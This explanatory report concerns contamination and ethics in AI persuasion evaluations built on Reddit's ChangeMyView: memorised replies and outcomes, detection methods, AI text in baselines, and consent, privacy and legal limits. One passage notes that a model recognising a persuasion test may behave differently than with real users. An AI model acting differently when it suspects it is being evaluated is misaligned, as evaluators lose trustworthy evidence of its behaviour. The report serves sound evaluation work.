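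Anyone can search Dolma for a particular post, but outsiders can't search the training data of closed models such as GPT or Claude. In 2024, Soldaini and colleagues complained that the developers of such models disclosed little or nothing about their data, sometimes not even its size. It seems safest to assume that a current model has seen many of the posts and replies from 2013 to 2015, unless its developer can show otherwise. It is much less certain that the model has seen them linked to their deltas.

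### Four kinds of exposure

Which scores we should distrust depends on whether the model saw the post, the reply or the delta during training. For tests with new participants, the equivalents are the issue statement, the human message and the measured effect.

| What the model saw | When it writes replies to posts | When it judges which reply won | When it tries to persuade new participants |
|---|---|---|---|
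| The post | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| The human replies | It can reuse their arguments | It may favour replies it recognises | It can reuse the old message's arguments |
| Which reply earned a delta | No direct help | It can answer from memory | No direct help |
| A description of the test | It may recognise the test | It may apply published findings | It may recognise the test |

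Having seen only the post matters least, because the evaluator shows it to the model anyway.

A model can score higher as a writer if it has **seen the replies** in training. Suppose a challenger changed the shoe poster's mind by mentioning guests who wear orthopaedic shoes. A model that has read this reply can make the same point in better prose, and raters may prefer its version. If the model would never have thought of the point itself, the score overestimates how well it would do with a new post. The problem should be smaller for common topics like the minimum wage, because thousands of people have argued about them and a model that has learned their arguments can reuse them in reply to new posts.

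Having seen the replies in training can also help an AI judge, even if it has never seen a delta. Soldaini and colleagues removed comments with fewer than three votes, and winning replies may pass such a filter more often than losing ones. If the training data contained 60% of winning replies but only 40% of losing ones, a judge that recognised every reply it had seen could choose the familiar one and guess when both or neither were familiar. It would recognise only the winner in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and only the loser in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, and would have to guess in the other 48%. With half of those guesses correct, it would score 36 + 24 = 60% without assessing persuasiveness at all, slightly better than GPT-5.4 mini did on Arnaudo and colleagues' pairs.

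**Having seen the outcomes** spoils the answer key. If a judge remembers the outcome of a share c of the pairs and judges the rest with accuracy a, its score is

c + (1 − c)a

A judge that has memorized a tenth of the outcomes and is right on 57% of the rest would score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.57 ≈ 61%. That gain of about four points matters when competing methods are only a few points apart.

Under the same formula, the low scores of AI judges also limit how many outcomes they can have recalled. GPT-5.4 mini would reach its 56.9% by recalling about 14% of the outcomes and guessing on the rest. It can't have recalled many more unless it did worse than guessing on the other pairs.

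Knowing which reply persuaded the poster helps a model directly only if it also remembers what that reply argued. It can then reuse an argument that worked on the same person.

The effect of **having read about the test** is harder to assess. OpenAI's system cards leave out the rubric, so reading them wouldn't teach a model much about how to please the raters. But a model that recognises a prompt as part of a persuasion test could behave differently than it would with a real user. A judge may also have read that longer replies tend to win, which is legitimate to use because it is true of the forum.

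### When practice is part of the ability

A model may also have become better at arguing in general by training on forum posts. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls practice on similar examples "task contamination" and distinguishes it from having seen the test items. In its example, a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may still need to reason to solve a fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may only have to complete a familiar pattern.

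This kind of practice is a problem for a test of reasoning, because the evaluator wants to know how the model reached its answer, but a safety test of persuasion mostly measures what a model can do to people. A model that has learned from a million replies to concede a small point before disputing the main one can do the same with someone who has never heard of ChangeMyView. That person is just as persuaded as if the model had worked out the technique itself, so evaluators shouldn't try to remove this skill from the score. However, practice on long written replies may not carry over to a phone call or a chat with a frightened customer, and a forum score doesn't show whether it does.

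### Why a leaked mathematics test is different

A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, so a model that has memorised it can get full marks without solving anything. There is no such answer to memorise for a persuasive reply, and raters have to like the whole text.

If a model recited word for word the same human replies that evaluators use as the baseline, the two sets of texts would be identical and the model's win probability, with ties split, would be about 50%. Recitation therefore can't explain a score above 80% unless the model recites better replies than the ones in the baseline. That is possible when the baseline is a random sample, because the model could recite the best of ten replies to a post and be compared with an average one.

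Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied how hard it is to recite long answers in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. They trained small models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test with 5,000 competition problems, and then had the models write out solutions. Scores changed little with up to about ten copies, but jumped almost to the maximum at around 100. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, because the models had memorised particular solutions without getting better at mathematics.

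Longer solutions were harder to recite, because one wrong word can lead a model away from the memorised text. Randomness also made recitation harder. Models usually choose each word partly at random, and when Schaeffer and colleagues raised this randomness from zero to a common setting, the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40, while those of lightly contaminated models only halved. A ChangeMyView reply can run to several hundred words, so a small model that has seen it a few times probably couldn't reproduce it. But the model might still remember the main argument, which would be enough to write a better version.

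An AI judge chooses between only two options, so even a faint memory of a debate's outcome is enough to sway its answer. Remembering outcomes is therefore a greater danger to tests of AI judges than reciting memorised text is to tests of AI writing.

### How much models remember

Researchers can measure the effect of contamination by adding test questions to the training data on purpose. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) did this with questions from seven multiple-choice and similar tests. The table gives the percentage of questions that two of the study's models answered correctly. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that store what a model has learned.

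| Model size | Never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies raised the smaller model's score by 6 points and the larger one's by more than 15. The larger model had also trained on more text, in proportion to its size.

Training on more new text can undo the effect. Bordt and colleagues trained the small model on some questions 144 times early on, then continued with new text. Eventually, the model did no better on those questions than on ones left out of training. When they kept repeating the same text instead, the model never completely lost its advantage on those questions. They also added test questions four times to the training of OLMo-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. This raised its scores by an average of 17 points, but 87% of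 the gain was gone after 13% of the remaining training.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that a single copy could raise scores on three tests. Ten copies did almost nothing in Schaeffer's mathematics result, but those models were much smaller and had to write out whole solutions. Two of the three tests in *Hubble* only required choosing an answer, which is closer to an AI judge's task.

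Wei and colleagues, in *Hubble*, and Bordt and colleagues both found that larger models memorize more, that models trained on more text memorize less, and that the effect of early exposure fades. But memorization was strongest in Bordt's experiments when copies were spread evenly through training, and in *Hubble* when they were concentrated in the last quarter. Either pattern could occur with ChangeMyView, because a popular discussion may appear repeatedly in archives, crawls and papers, while reward-model data and Olmo 3's Reddit flashcards are added after pretraining. A small dataset added at that stage may have more effect than a huge archive used at the start.

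The wording of a question can also affect what a model recalls. In *Hubble*, models that had seen some questions in multiple-choice form did worse on fill-in-the-blank versions of them than on questions they had never seen. A model that has read a delta in a forum discussion may similarly fail to use it when asked whether reply A or reply B won.

The evidence on whether models learn from paraphrases is mixed. Models that had read several reworded versions of a person's biography could answer questions about that person. But models that had read reworded questions from a general-knowledge test couldn't answer the originals. An argument that many challengers make in their own words is perhaps more like the biography, although neither experiment tested arguments.

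We can't infer from these results how much a leading model of 2026 has memorized. Such a model is probably far larger than any in these experiments, which would increase memorization, but it has also trained on far more text, which would reduce it. Evaluators need to test the particular model directly, as researchers did in a memorization test reported in October 2026.

### Published experiments

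Messages and results from past persuasion experiments can reach training data through papers and public datasets. Anthropic published its 56 claims and the arguments for them in 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them. Such a model could reuse the best points from both the human and the AI arguments, which would give it an advantage over the human writers. Memorizing the old ratings wouldn't help it, because a new experiment measures whether new participants change their views.

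Having an experiment's results in the training data matters when a model has to predict them. A paper usually gives averages for groups of messages, so a model that has read it may know that the AI messages beat the human ones without knowing which of 50 messages worked best. A public dataset with a rating for every message would also reveal which one worked best.

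## How to test for contamination and reduce it

A ChangeMyView discussion can be in a model's training data without affecting the model's score, because the advantage from memorised text can fade as training continues. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found the same effect for mathematics and programming questions. Evaluators therefore need to check both whether the training data included the discussion and whether the finished model uses it.

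### What each method can detect

An overlap search looks for runs of words that appear in both the test and the training data. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3, according to *WinoWhat* by Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025). On ChangeMyView, evaluators should remove quotations first, because challengers often copy lines from the post, and a match for the post may come from a reply that quotes it. To show that the model could have learned which reply won, evaluators also need to find the comment in which the poster awarded a delta, ideally in the same document as the winning reply. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* by Xu, Guan and colleagues (2024) describes exposure to a test's answers as the most severe kind of contamination but relatively easy to detect. It is harder to detect on ChangeMyView because the answer is in a separate comment.

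Overlap searches also miss reworded copies. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) describes searches that compare meaning instead of exact words, but these could also match posts by two people who independently made the same argument. Both kinds of search need the training data, which the developers of closed models rarely share.

Text completion can test for contamination in any model that accepts prompts. The evaluator supplies the post and the first 50 words of an old reply, asks for the rest, and measures how much of the continuation matches the original. If the model reproduces an anecdote about the challenger's grandmother word for word, the reply was almost certainly in its training data, but a model that doesn't reproduce the text may still have learned the argument.

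Evaluators can adapt this method to test for outcome recall by showing a model only the first 15 words of two replies and asking which earned the delta. That is too little text to judge an argument, so a high score would suggest that the model remembers the outcome. But even short openings contain clues that could raise the score without recall. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand online discussions, 18 models averaged 38.0% on a subset of questions when they had only the wording of the question, compared with 43.9% on the full test.

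Membership inference uses the probabilities that a model gives to each word. A model usually finds text from its training data less surprising, so evaluators can calculate

average surprise = −(1/n) × Σ log p(word given the words before it)

where n is the number of words, and check whether it is unusually low for old replies. The difficulty is finding a fair comparison. A reply from 2014 may be less surprising than one from 2026 just because the model has read more about the events of 2014. Comparing it with an AI paraphrase doesn't solve this, since language models tend to find AI-written text predictable. Many closed models don't reveal the necessary probabilities, and even a clear result shows only that the model saw the reply, not that it knows about the delta.

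The most direct way to measure how much contamination matters is to compare a model's scores on posts from before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. *LongSocialBench* compares scores on Stack Exchange discussions from 2008 to 2018 with scores on Hacker News discussions from early 2026. Models had no consistent advantage on the older discussions. But the two sets come from different sites, and if the Stack Exchange questions were harder, that could have hidden an advantage from memory. The paper acknowledges that the comparison can't rule out contamination.

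Using ChangeMyView for both periods would be better, but it would take a lot of data. Suppose a judge gets 57% of new pairs right and 61% of old ones, the gap we would expect if it had memorized a tenth of the old outcomes. Evaluators would need about 2,400 pairs from each period for an 80% chance of detecting this gap. Tan's corpus yielded 4,263 pairs in 32 months, or about 133 a month. At that rate, collecting enough new pairs would take 18 months, and by then the newest models would probably have been trained on many of them.

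The old pairs may also be easier than the new ones. To check, evaluators can run a method with no memory of the forum, such as choosing the longer reply, on both sets. If that method scores 60% on old pairs and 58% on new ones, about two of the judge's four extra points probably don't come from memory.

### The October 2026 memory test

Arnaudo and colleagues tested for outcome recall without using new posts. They gave GPT-5.4 mini 1,600 exchanges from Tan's corpus, each with a post and one reply, and asked whether the reply had changed the poster's view. Half of the replies had earned a delta. The model judged each exchange twice, using the same text with anything that identified the platform removed. One prompt didn't mention the source, while the other named ChangeMyView and explained deltas. If the model had memorised outcomes, naming the forum should have made them easier to recall.

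| | Source hidden | Source named |
|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 53.6% correct | 53.6% correct |
| Replies with a delta | 37.9% | 43–46% |
| Replies without a delta | 69.4% | 62–64% |

Naming the forum changed the model's overall accuracy by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to +2.3. It changed the model's answer in 369 exchanges, turning 185 right answers into wrong ones and 184 wrong answers into right ones. The model leaned heavily towards "no change" when the source was hidden, and naming the source made it more often answer that there was a change.

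We can work out how much recall these results leave room for. With the source hidden, the model was wrong 46.4% of the time. If naming the source triggered perfect recall for a share c of the exchanges, accuracy should rise by about 0.464c. The upper end of the interval is 2.3 points, so

c = 0.023 ÷ 0.464 ≈ 5%

But a model that has memorised a discussion might recall it from the post alone, and naming the forum would then add nothing. If the model recalled a share c of the outcomes without any cue and guessed the rest at random, its accuracy would be 0.5 + c/2. On that assumption, c is about 7% for an accuracy of 53.6%, and about 12% for the upper end of its interval, 56.1%.

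Arnaudo and colleagues argue that because the model leaned towards "no change", recall is unlikely to explain why it slightly beat chance. This argument is weak. A model that had memorized 7% of the outcomes and predicted a change for a third of the other replies would be right on about 38% of replies with a delta and 69% of those without, almost exactly the observed figures.

That amount of recall could account for the same model's 56.9% on matched pairs. Recalling either reply's outcome is enough to answer a pair, so a model that independently recalled 7.2% of outcomes could answer 1 − 0.928² ≈ 14% of pairs from memory, and guessing on the rest would bring its score to about 57%. A model with no memory of the outcomes but a slight ability to recognise persuasive replies could produce similar scores, which seems at least as plausible. The test therefore shows that recall is limited, but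 does not rule out that it affected the paper's predictions.

The test also needs a positive control, a case where we know the model has memorized the outcome. Researchers could train a copy of an open model on some of the deltas and check whether naming the forum improves its accuracy on them. Otherwise, we don't know whether naming the forum helps a model recall outcomes it has memorized.

GPT-5.4 mini is a small model, and larger ones generally memorise more, so the limits of 5% and 7% don't apply to the leading models. The test also doesn't measure whether a model reuses arguments when it writes.

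### Old posts, new posts and AI-written text

Tan's corpus is too old to contain AI-written replies, but current models have probably trained on much of it. A model can't have trained on posts from after its cutoff, but AI may have written some of the "human" replies in them. No period avoids both problems for a current model. Posts from just before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 are almost as certain to be human-written as Tan's, but they are also old enough to be in the training data. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) flagged about 1.3% of Reddit posts from January to November 2022 as AI-written, which is below the detector's usual false positive rate.

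Estimates for later years vary widely. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) covers long comments from 2022 to 2024 in 51 Reddit communities, including ChangeMyView. Discussion forums had the lowest rates of AI-written comments. The highest monthly rate in any of them was 1.28%, in the politics forum, so ChangeMyView never exceeded that. These rates include only comments that the detector rated at least 99% likely to be AI-written. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled the overall estimate.

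Even the doubled figure may be too low. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested the same detector on Reddit-style comments written by language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.79 for comments by GPT-4o, but only 0.55 to 0.66 for comments by three other models. It scored 0.88 to 0.97 for posts. La Cava and colleagues' comments were longer, which makes detection easier, but their figure is still best read as a minimum.

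The more recent figures come from companies that sell detectors. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports Pangram's estimate that people wrote 98% of Reddit replies, while AI text was far more common in posts that start a discussion. Pangram's data came from users of its browser extension, whose reading may not be typical. nss magazine's *Is Reddit the last truly social space?* cites Originality.ai's estimate that AI probably wrote 14.7% of Reddit posts in 2025. The human baseline consists of replies, so the share of AI text in it is probably closer to 2% than to 15%.

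A few AI-written replies in the baseline would make little difference to a writing test. Suppose a model has a true win probability A against people, and a share x of the baseline comes from AI systems that write equally well. The measured score is then

(1 − x)A + x/2

If A is 80%, the score falls to 79.4% when x is 2% and to 75.5% when x is 15%. A baseline of delta-winning replies could contain a higher share of AI text than the forum as a whole. If AI wrote 2% of all replies and its replies earned deltas three times as often as human ones, it would have written about 6% of the delta-winning replies.

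Contamination can raise a model's score on old posts because the model may remember the replies, while AI text in the baseline can lower its score on new ones. If nothing else differs between the two sets of posts, the true score should lie between the two measured scores. A small gap between them would therefore suggest that both errors are small.

Evaluators could remove every reply that a detector flags, but this has limited use because detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text. If 60 of 2,000 replies were AI-written, a detector that catches 60% of AI text and wrongly flags 1.7% of human text would remove 36 AI replies and 33 human ones, leaving 24 AI replies in the baseline. Detectors also disagree. Pew Research Center found that two of them gave the same answer for 96% of webpages, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61. These figures imply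 that both detectors flagged only about half of the pages that either one flagged.

False alarms may also be more common for some writers than for others. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), a detector flagged 1.9% of posts by Reddit users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by Reddit users in general. The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may really have been AI-written. It would still be better to keep every reply and report the score with and without the flagged ones.

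### Which remedies work

**Fresh posts**, meaning posts written after the model's training cutoff, are the best remedy for contamination in an AI judge, because the model can't have memorized outcomes that came after its training data. Evaluators have to turn off web search, or the model could look up the thread. They should also leave a few months between the cutoff and the first post they use, since later stages of training may include newer text. Each new model needs a new set of posts, because it may have trained on the old ones. Scores on different sets aren't comparable, so evaluators also have to retest older models on the new set. Reddit's decision to close its public API will make new posts harder to collect.

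**Private items** stay useful for longer. Cheng and colleagues list encryption and strict access controls among the ways to keep test data out of training. These measures can protect opinions and arguments that the evaluator commissioned, provided the developer agrees not to train on the prompts it receives during testing. They can't protect a public discussion such as the shoe thread, because the original remains on Reddit even if the evaluator encrypts a copy.

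**Paraphrasing** old material takes little effort but doesn't suit persuasion tests well. The poster gave the delta to the original reply, and a paraphrase might not have persuaded them. Paraphrasing the post doesn't help much with a writing test either, since a model that remembers a good argument on the topic can use it however the post is worded.

A model's score can fall after paraphrasing for reasons other than memorisation. Gevers and colleagues reworded a common-sense test in which models choose the right word to fill a gap. Every model they tested did worse, with the largest Llama 2 model falling from 78% to 70%. But when they compared items that were in the training data with items that weren't, they found that memorisation had very little effect. The rewording had apparently made the test harder. The researchers also had to correct 433 of the AI-generated paraphrases by hand.

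**Newly commissioned human arguments** address both sides of the dating problem. The model can't have seen them, and evaluators can monitor how people write them and block pasting, although a determined writer could still copy an AI's answer from a phone. This is the most expensive remedy, and evaluators have to pay enough to get serious effort. The new arguments also have no deltas, so evaluators need new participants to provide the outcomes before they can test an AI judge on them.

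The easiest check for a writing test is to **compare the AI's replies with the original thread**. A search for shared runs of 13 words will catch copying, but the AI is more likely to reuse ideas, which is harder to interpret. Almost anyone arguing against a shoes-off rule might mention guests with bad feet, so some overlap is normal.

Fresh threads show how much overlap to expect. Suppose people list the main points in the AI's replies and find that 70% also appear in the old threads, compared with 62% in fresh threads with a similar number of replies. The eight-percentage-point difference may come from remembering old replies, though the model could also just be more familiar with the old topics. If the overlap is the same in both sets, the model probably isn't getting much help from the old replies. Evaluators shouldn't discard every AI reply that shares a point with the thread, because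 that would remove many of the best arguments and make the model's score too low.

### A procedure for evaluators

1. Find out the model's training cutoff and turn off web search. Count a post as fresh only if it appeared at least three months after the cutoff.
2. Collect an old set and a fresh set from ChangeMyView with the same filters. Match them on topic, length and number of replies. For a writing test, 200 posts in each set is a reasonable start. If scores for individual posts have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between the sets will have a margin of error of about 6 points.
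3. Before testing, decide how large a gap between the sets would make the old posts unusable.
4. Search open training collections such as Dolma for the old posts, replies and delta comments. Treat a match as a warning. For a closed model, the lack of a match is not an all-clear.
5. If the model will act as a judge, ask about each old pair with the forum named and with it hidden, then again with only the opening words of each reply. Run the opening-words test on fresh pairs too. Try the prompts on an open model trained on some of the outcomes, to check that they can reveal recall.
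6. If the model will write replies, have it answer both sets of posts. Remove quotations, search for copied runs of words, and compare how many arguments it shares with the old and fresh threads.
7. Have the same raters score both sets in the same period, without telling them which set a post belongs to. Report the two scores separately, along with the difference and its margin of error.
8. If the gap exceeds the limit from step 3, rely on the fresh posts. If the margin of error is too wide to tell, collect more posts before using the old ones.
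9. For results that will affect a decision about releasing a model, repeat the test on a small private set of new opinions and commissioned human arguments. Run at least one older model on the same set, so that later scores have something to be compared with.

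## What is owed to the people who wrote the posts

People who write on ChangeMyView post in public, but they haven't agreed to help test AI models. A challenger who answered the shoe post was trying to change one person's mind, but years later an evaluator may show that reply to paid raters to test whether a company's new model argues better. The challenger might be flattered, but may also have deleted the reply long ago because it mentioned a relative's illness.

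### Arguments for and against reuse

People who write in public don't necessarily expect researchers to use what they write. This complicates the simplest argument for reuse, which is that anyone can read the posts. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* (Reagle, 2023) cites a survey of 368 Twitter users, most of whom thought researchers shouldn't use tweets without consent, although their answers depended on who was doing the research and why.

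Reddit users may be more relaxed. Reagle interviewed 30 people who had deleted posts from advice forums. Of the 23 who said how they felt about deleted posts surviving in archives, 16 weren't concerned and none was very concerned. But only about 7% of the people Reagle contacted responded, and those who care most about privacy may be the least willing to discuss it with a stranger. Reagle also didn't ask about tests by AI companies.

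Another argument for reuse is that nobody tries to change the authors' minds, whereas researchers did in the covert experiment of 2025. But authors can still be harmed if somebody connects a post with their real name. In *Reddit Research Ethics*, Reagle describes searching for the Reddit posts behind excerpts in research reports. Reagle found all three that the researchers had quoted word for word and 11 of the 19 that they had reworded.

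AI makes it cheaper to identify people from their posts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names and links removed. The agent correctly identified 67% of them, for $1 to $4 per profile. These users had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous. A single ChangeMyView reply reveals much less than years of posts, but searching for its wording can lead to the author's account and everything else posted there. Evaluators can largely avoid this risk by keeping the texts private and publishing only overall scores.

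The public benefits from knowing how persuasive AI models are, and the company learns how good its product is, but the people who wrote the posts get nothing. The public benefit seems large enough to justify using old replies as a baseline, because this does the writers very little harm. Training a more persuasive model on the same replies is harder to justify, since that would use people's arguments to build the ability that the test is meant to detect.

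Deleted posts are the hardest to justify using. On three popular advice forums, Reagle found that authors had deleted about 48% of posts, compared with 20% on technology forums. They commonly feared that someone they knew would recognise them. ChangeMyView wasn't part of the study, and its rate may be quite different. Research archives often keep copies of deleted posts, but an author who deletes a post has made their wishes fairly clear, and an evaluator rarely needs that particular post.

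### What the law requires

Under US federal rules, research involves "human subjects" if researchers get information by interacting with people or intervening in their lives, or if they use identifiable private information. Studies of public posts usually do neither. *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of how people with ADHD manage their time, analysed archived posts without collecting usernames and states that it falls outside the definition. The rules mainly cover research that the federal government funds or carries out, so they usually don't apply to a company testing its own model.

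Contacting posters can bring a study under rules that don't apply to copying their posts. Reagle collected public data without an ethics review, then applied for one before contacting anyone. A researcher who wants to avoid paperwork therefore has a reason not to ask posters what they think.

An exemption from review doesn't settle whether a study is ethical. Gliniecka, in *The ethics of publicly available data research*, warns that some researchers stop considering ethics once they have an exemption. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, did better. Its review process found no human subjects, but the study still treated the posts as sensitive because some mentioned self-harm and suicide.

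European data-protection law is stricter. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general exemption for public posts, and removing usernames isn't enough if someone could reasonably identify the posters by other means. AI makes that more likely because it can identify people cheaply. An evaluator doesn't always need consent, but does need a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the posters. The GDPR gives extra protection to information about political opinions, religious beliefs and health, and ChangeMyView contains many political opinions. It makes an exception for information that people have clearly made public about themselves. That may cover a poster's own views on abortion, but not what a challenger reveals about a sister's abortion.

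Unlike forum users, participants in past persuasion experiments usually gave some form of consent. Someone who wrote an argument for a university study may have agreed to let other researchers use it, but may never have considered that a company could use it to test a product. Whether the original consent covers this depends on the wording of the form, so evaluators should read it first and, if it is unclear, ask the original researchers or their ethics board. Removing names may not keep participants anonymous. Anthropic published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists. Lermen and colleagues picked out 33 who had described their past research, and judged that their agent correctly identified nine of them. A 250-word argument about space exploration reveals much less about its writer than an interview about someone's career, but donation dialogues may contain more personal details.

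### Reddit's terms and OpenAI's copy

Reddit users own what they write, but they give Reddit a broad licence to use it. Redact's *Reddit sells your posts to train AI* quotes the version in force since July 2026. The licence is permanent, Reddit can pass it on to other companies, and it explicitly covers AI training. This gives Reddit legal permission to share the posts, but it is weak evidence that users consented, since few people read such terms and nobody can post without accepting them.

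Researchers and companies who want the data face more restrictions. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* includes these rules:

- Everyone needs approval before collecting data through Reddit's API.
- Academic researchers must not keep copies for longer than their project needs, and must update their results to reflect deletions.
- Companies need written approval for commercial use.
- Nobody may try to identify users or infer sensitive characteristics such as their health or political affiliation.

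The last rule limits tests of tailored persuasion. An evaluator would break it by having a model guess the shoe poster's politics from their other posts and then adapt its argument.

Downloading the posts from a third-party archive doesn't remove these obligations. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of parents' and teenagers' posts about AI companions, used an archive that had no licence, and its authors note that Reddit's terms still applied to the posts.

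Reddit's first policy on public content, in May 2024, already addressed commercial use. According to Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024), Reddit wanted companies to pay for data through individual deals and to agree not to archive deleted posts. The blog Pixel Envy asked how the deletion term could work once a company had trained a model on a post that its author later deleted. Deleted posts are easy to handle in a test set, because the evaluator can remove them before the next test.

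OpenAI has one of these deals, but it told TechCrunch in early 2025 that its ChangeMyView test was unrelated to the deal and that it had no plans to release the test. ChangeMyView's moderators described the data as "a downloaded copy", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). OpenAI's system card for o3-mini refers to "existing human data" without mentioning permission, consent or deleted posts.

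So it is unclear what permission OpenAI relied on. "Unrelated" could mean that the deal didn't cover the test, in which case OpenAI may have needed separate approval. It could also mean only that the test wasn't the reason for the deal. The moderators didn't seem troubled by the test, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't experimented on people without their consent.

### Reddit's lawsuits

Reddit has sued AI companies that it accuses of taking posts without permission. In 2025 it sued Anthropic in a California state court for allegedly copying posts to train Claude. Anthropic tried to move the case to federal court as a copyright dispute, but in March 2026 federal judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. She found that Reddit's claims went beyond copying, because they also concerned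 breaking its access rules, burdening its servers and interfering with its privacy promises to users. The ruling settled only where the case would be heard, and Rijo wrote in September that Anthropic had not yet had to answer the allegations on the merits.

The ruling could matter for evaluators because fair use, which AI companies have relied on in cases about books, is a defence against copyright claims but not breach of contract claims. If a company copies posts without permission for a safety test, its good purpose may not be a defence either.

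In October 2025 Reddit also sued the AI search company Perplexity and several data scrapers, including SerpApi, for allegedly taking Reddit posts from Google's search results. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that a federal judge in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss the case. The ruling came at the end of July 2026, days after news that another judge had dismissed Google's similar suit against SerpApi but let Google refile it. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt objects that Reddit is suing over posts whose copyright belongs to its users.

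Reddit's users aren't suing in either case. If Reddit wins, it will have more control over who uses their posts, but users still won't have a say in whether a company tests its model on what they wrote.

### Practical safeguards

Asking every author for consent would rarely work. Suppose an evaluator needs 200 posts, each with one human reply, and wants permission from both authors. If 7% of people respond, as in Reagle's study, and all of them agree, the evaluator will get both permissions for only 0.07 × 0.07 ≈ 0.5% of posts, and would have to start with about 41,000. Many accounts from 2013 are probably abandoned. Reddit also doesn't let automated accounts send private messages without the recipient's explicit consent.

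**Asking the moderators** is much easier. One moderator told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers, especially those who approach them beforehand. Moderators can't consent on behalf of users, but they can point out problems and post a notice that lets people withdraw their replies.

Honouring deletions means checking, shortly before each test, that every post and reply is still online. Most of the deletions that Reagle tracked happened within a week, and by day 40 there were only a few each day, so evaluators who collect fresh threads should wait at least a month before using them. Moderators also remove comments, including some that their writers may have wanted to keep. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) used comments removed by moderators but left out those that users had deleted themselves. The removed comments were necessary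 because the study was about moderation, but a persuasion test can leave out both kinds.

Removing usernames is easy, but evaluators should also look for names and links inside the text. They could leave out posts with sensitive disclosures, but the remaining posts would then lean towards subjects like shoes and food, on which people may be easier to persuade. Where the text is sent also matters. *r/ADHD* used an OpenAI model to label its posts, and noted that OpenAI's terms rule out training on such data by default.

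Paraphrasing protects people whose posts appear as examples in published reports, provided that someone checks that the paraphrase can't be traced, but the persuasion experiment itself still needs the original wording. The same researchers put each of their paraphrases into search engines to make sure that it didn't lead to the original post. *Cyber Exodus* (2026), a study of burnout among cybersecurity workers, combined several posts into each example. OpenAI's published version of the shoe post is less than half the forum's minimum length, so OpenAI must have shortened or rewritten it, but anyone can still search for the title.

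### Privacy and reproducibility

Other researchers can't check a test without knowing what was in it, but publishing the posts exposes the people who wrote them and makes it more likely that future models will train on the posts. A common compromise is to publish only the posts' ID numbers, as *What Parents Can See* plans to do. Others can then download the posts that are still online, which leaves out any that have been deleted.

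Sharing ID numbers instead of text works less well for matched pairs. If the post and both replies each have a 10% chance of disappearing, only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the pairs survive, and a model's score could change just because the test has changed. Rebuilding the set also requires Reddit's approval, and anyone with the ID numbers can still find the people who wrote the posts.

Evaluators could instead keep the texts private and let outside researchers run their own analyses on them without taking copies. Reddit is developing something similar with OpenMined, a privacy-technology organisation, for academics who study its communities. An outsider with this kind of access to OpenAI's test could check whether the human replies had earned deltas and whether their authors had since deleted any of them.

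OpenAI has good reasons not to publish the posts and replies. But privacy doesn't explain why it also left out the rubric, the prompt and the number of posts, none of which would identify anyone.

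## Protecting the people who take part

Evaluators can ask the people they recruit for permission, which is rarely possible with the people who wrote old posts. The risks differ between raters, who judge how well a reply would persuade somebody else, and participants, whose own opinions the evaluator is trying to change. A rater might also change their mind, but only by accident.

### What each role calls for

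The table sets out what seems reasonable for each role.

| | Raters | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | To judging arguments, some of them on painful subjects | To a study that may try to change their views |
| What evaluators may withhold until the end | Which texts an AI wrote | Which side the AI will argue, and perhaps that it is an AI |
| Pay | For time, never for particular ratings | For time, never for changing or keeping an opinion |
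| Right to stop | Skip any post without losing pay | Leave the conversation without losing pay |
| Exposure to harmful or false claims | Many arguments addressed to someone else | Fewer arguments, but aimed at the participant |
| Debriefing | Who wrote the texts, and whether anyone checked the facts | The purpose of the test, and corrections of false claims |

Researchers can tell raters almost everything about the test beforehand, because raters already expect the replies to be persuasive. The risk is that reading the replies could change the raters' own opinions. In the study of 19 models by Hackenburg and colleagues, even one short AI message changed its readers' opinions, and a rater may read dozens of replies in an afternoon. Raters may be less affected because they are thinking about somebody else's opinion. But a test like OpenAI's doesn't measure the raters' own views, so nobody would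 notice if they changed.

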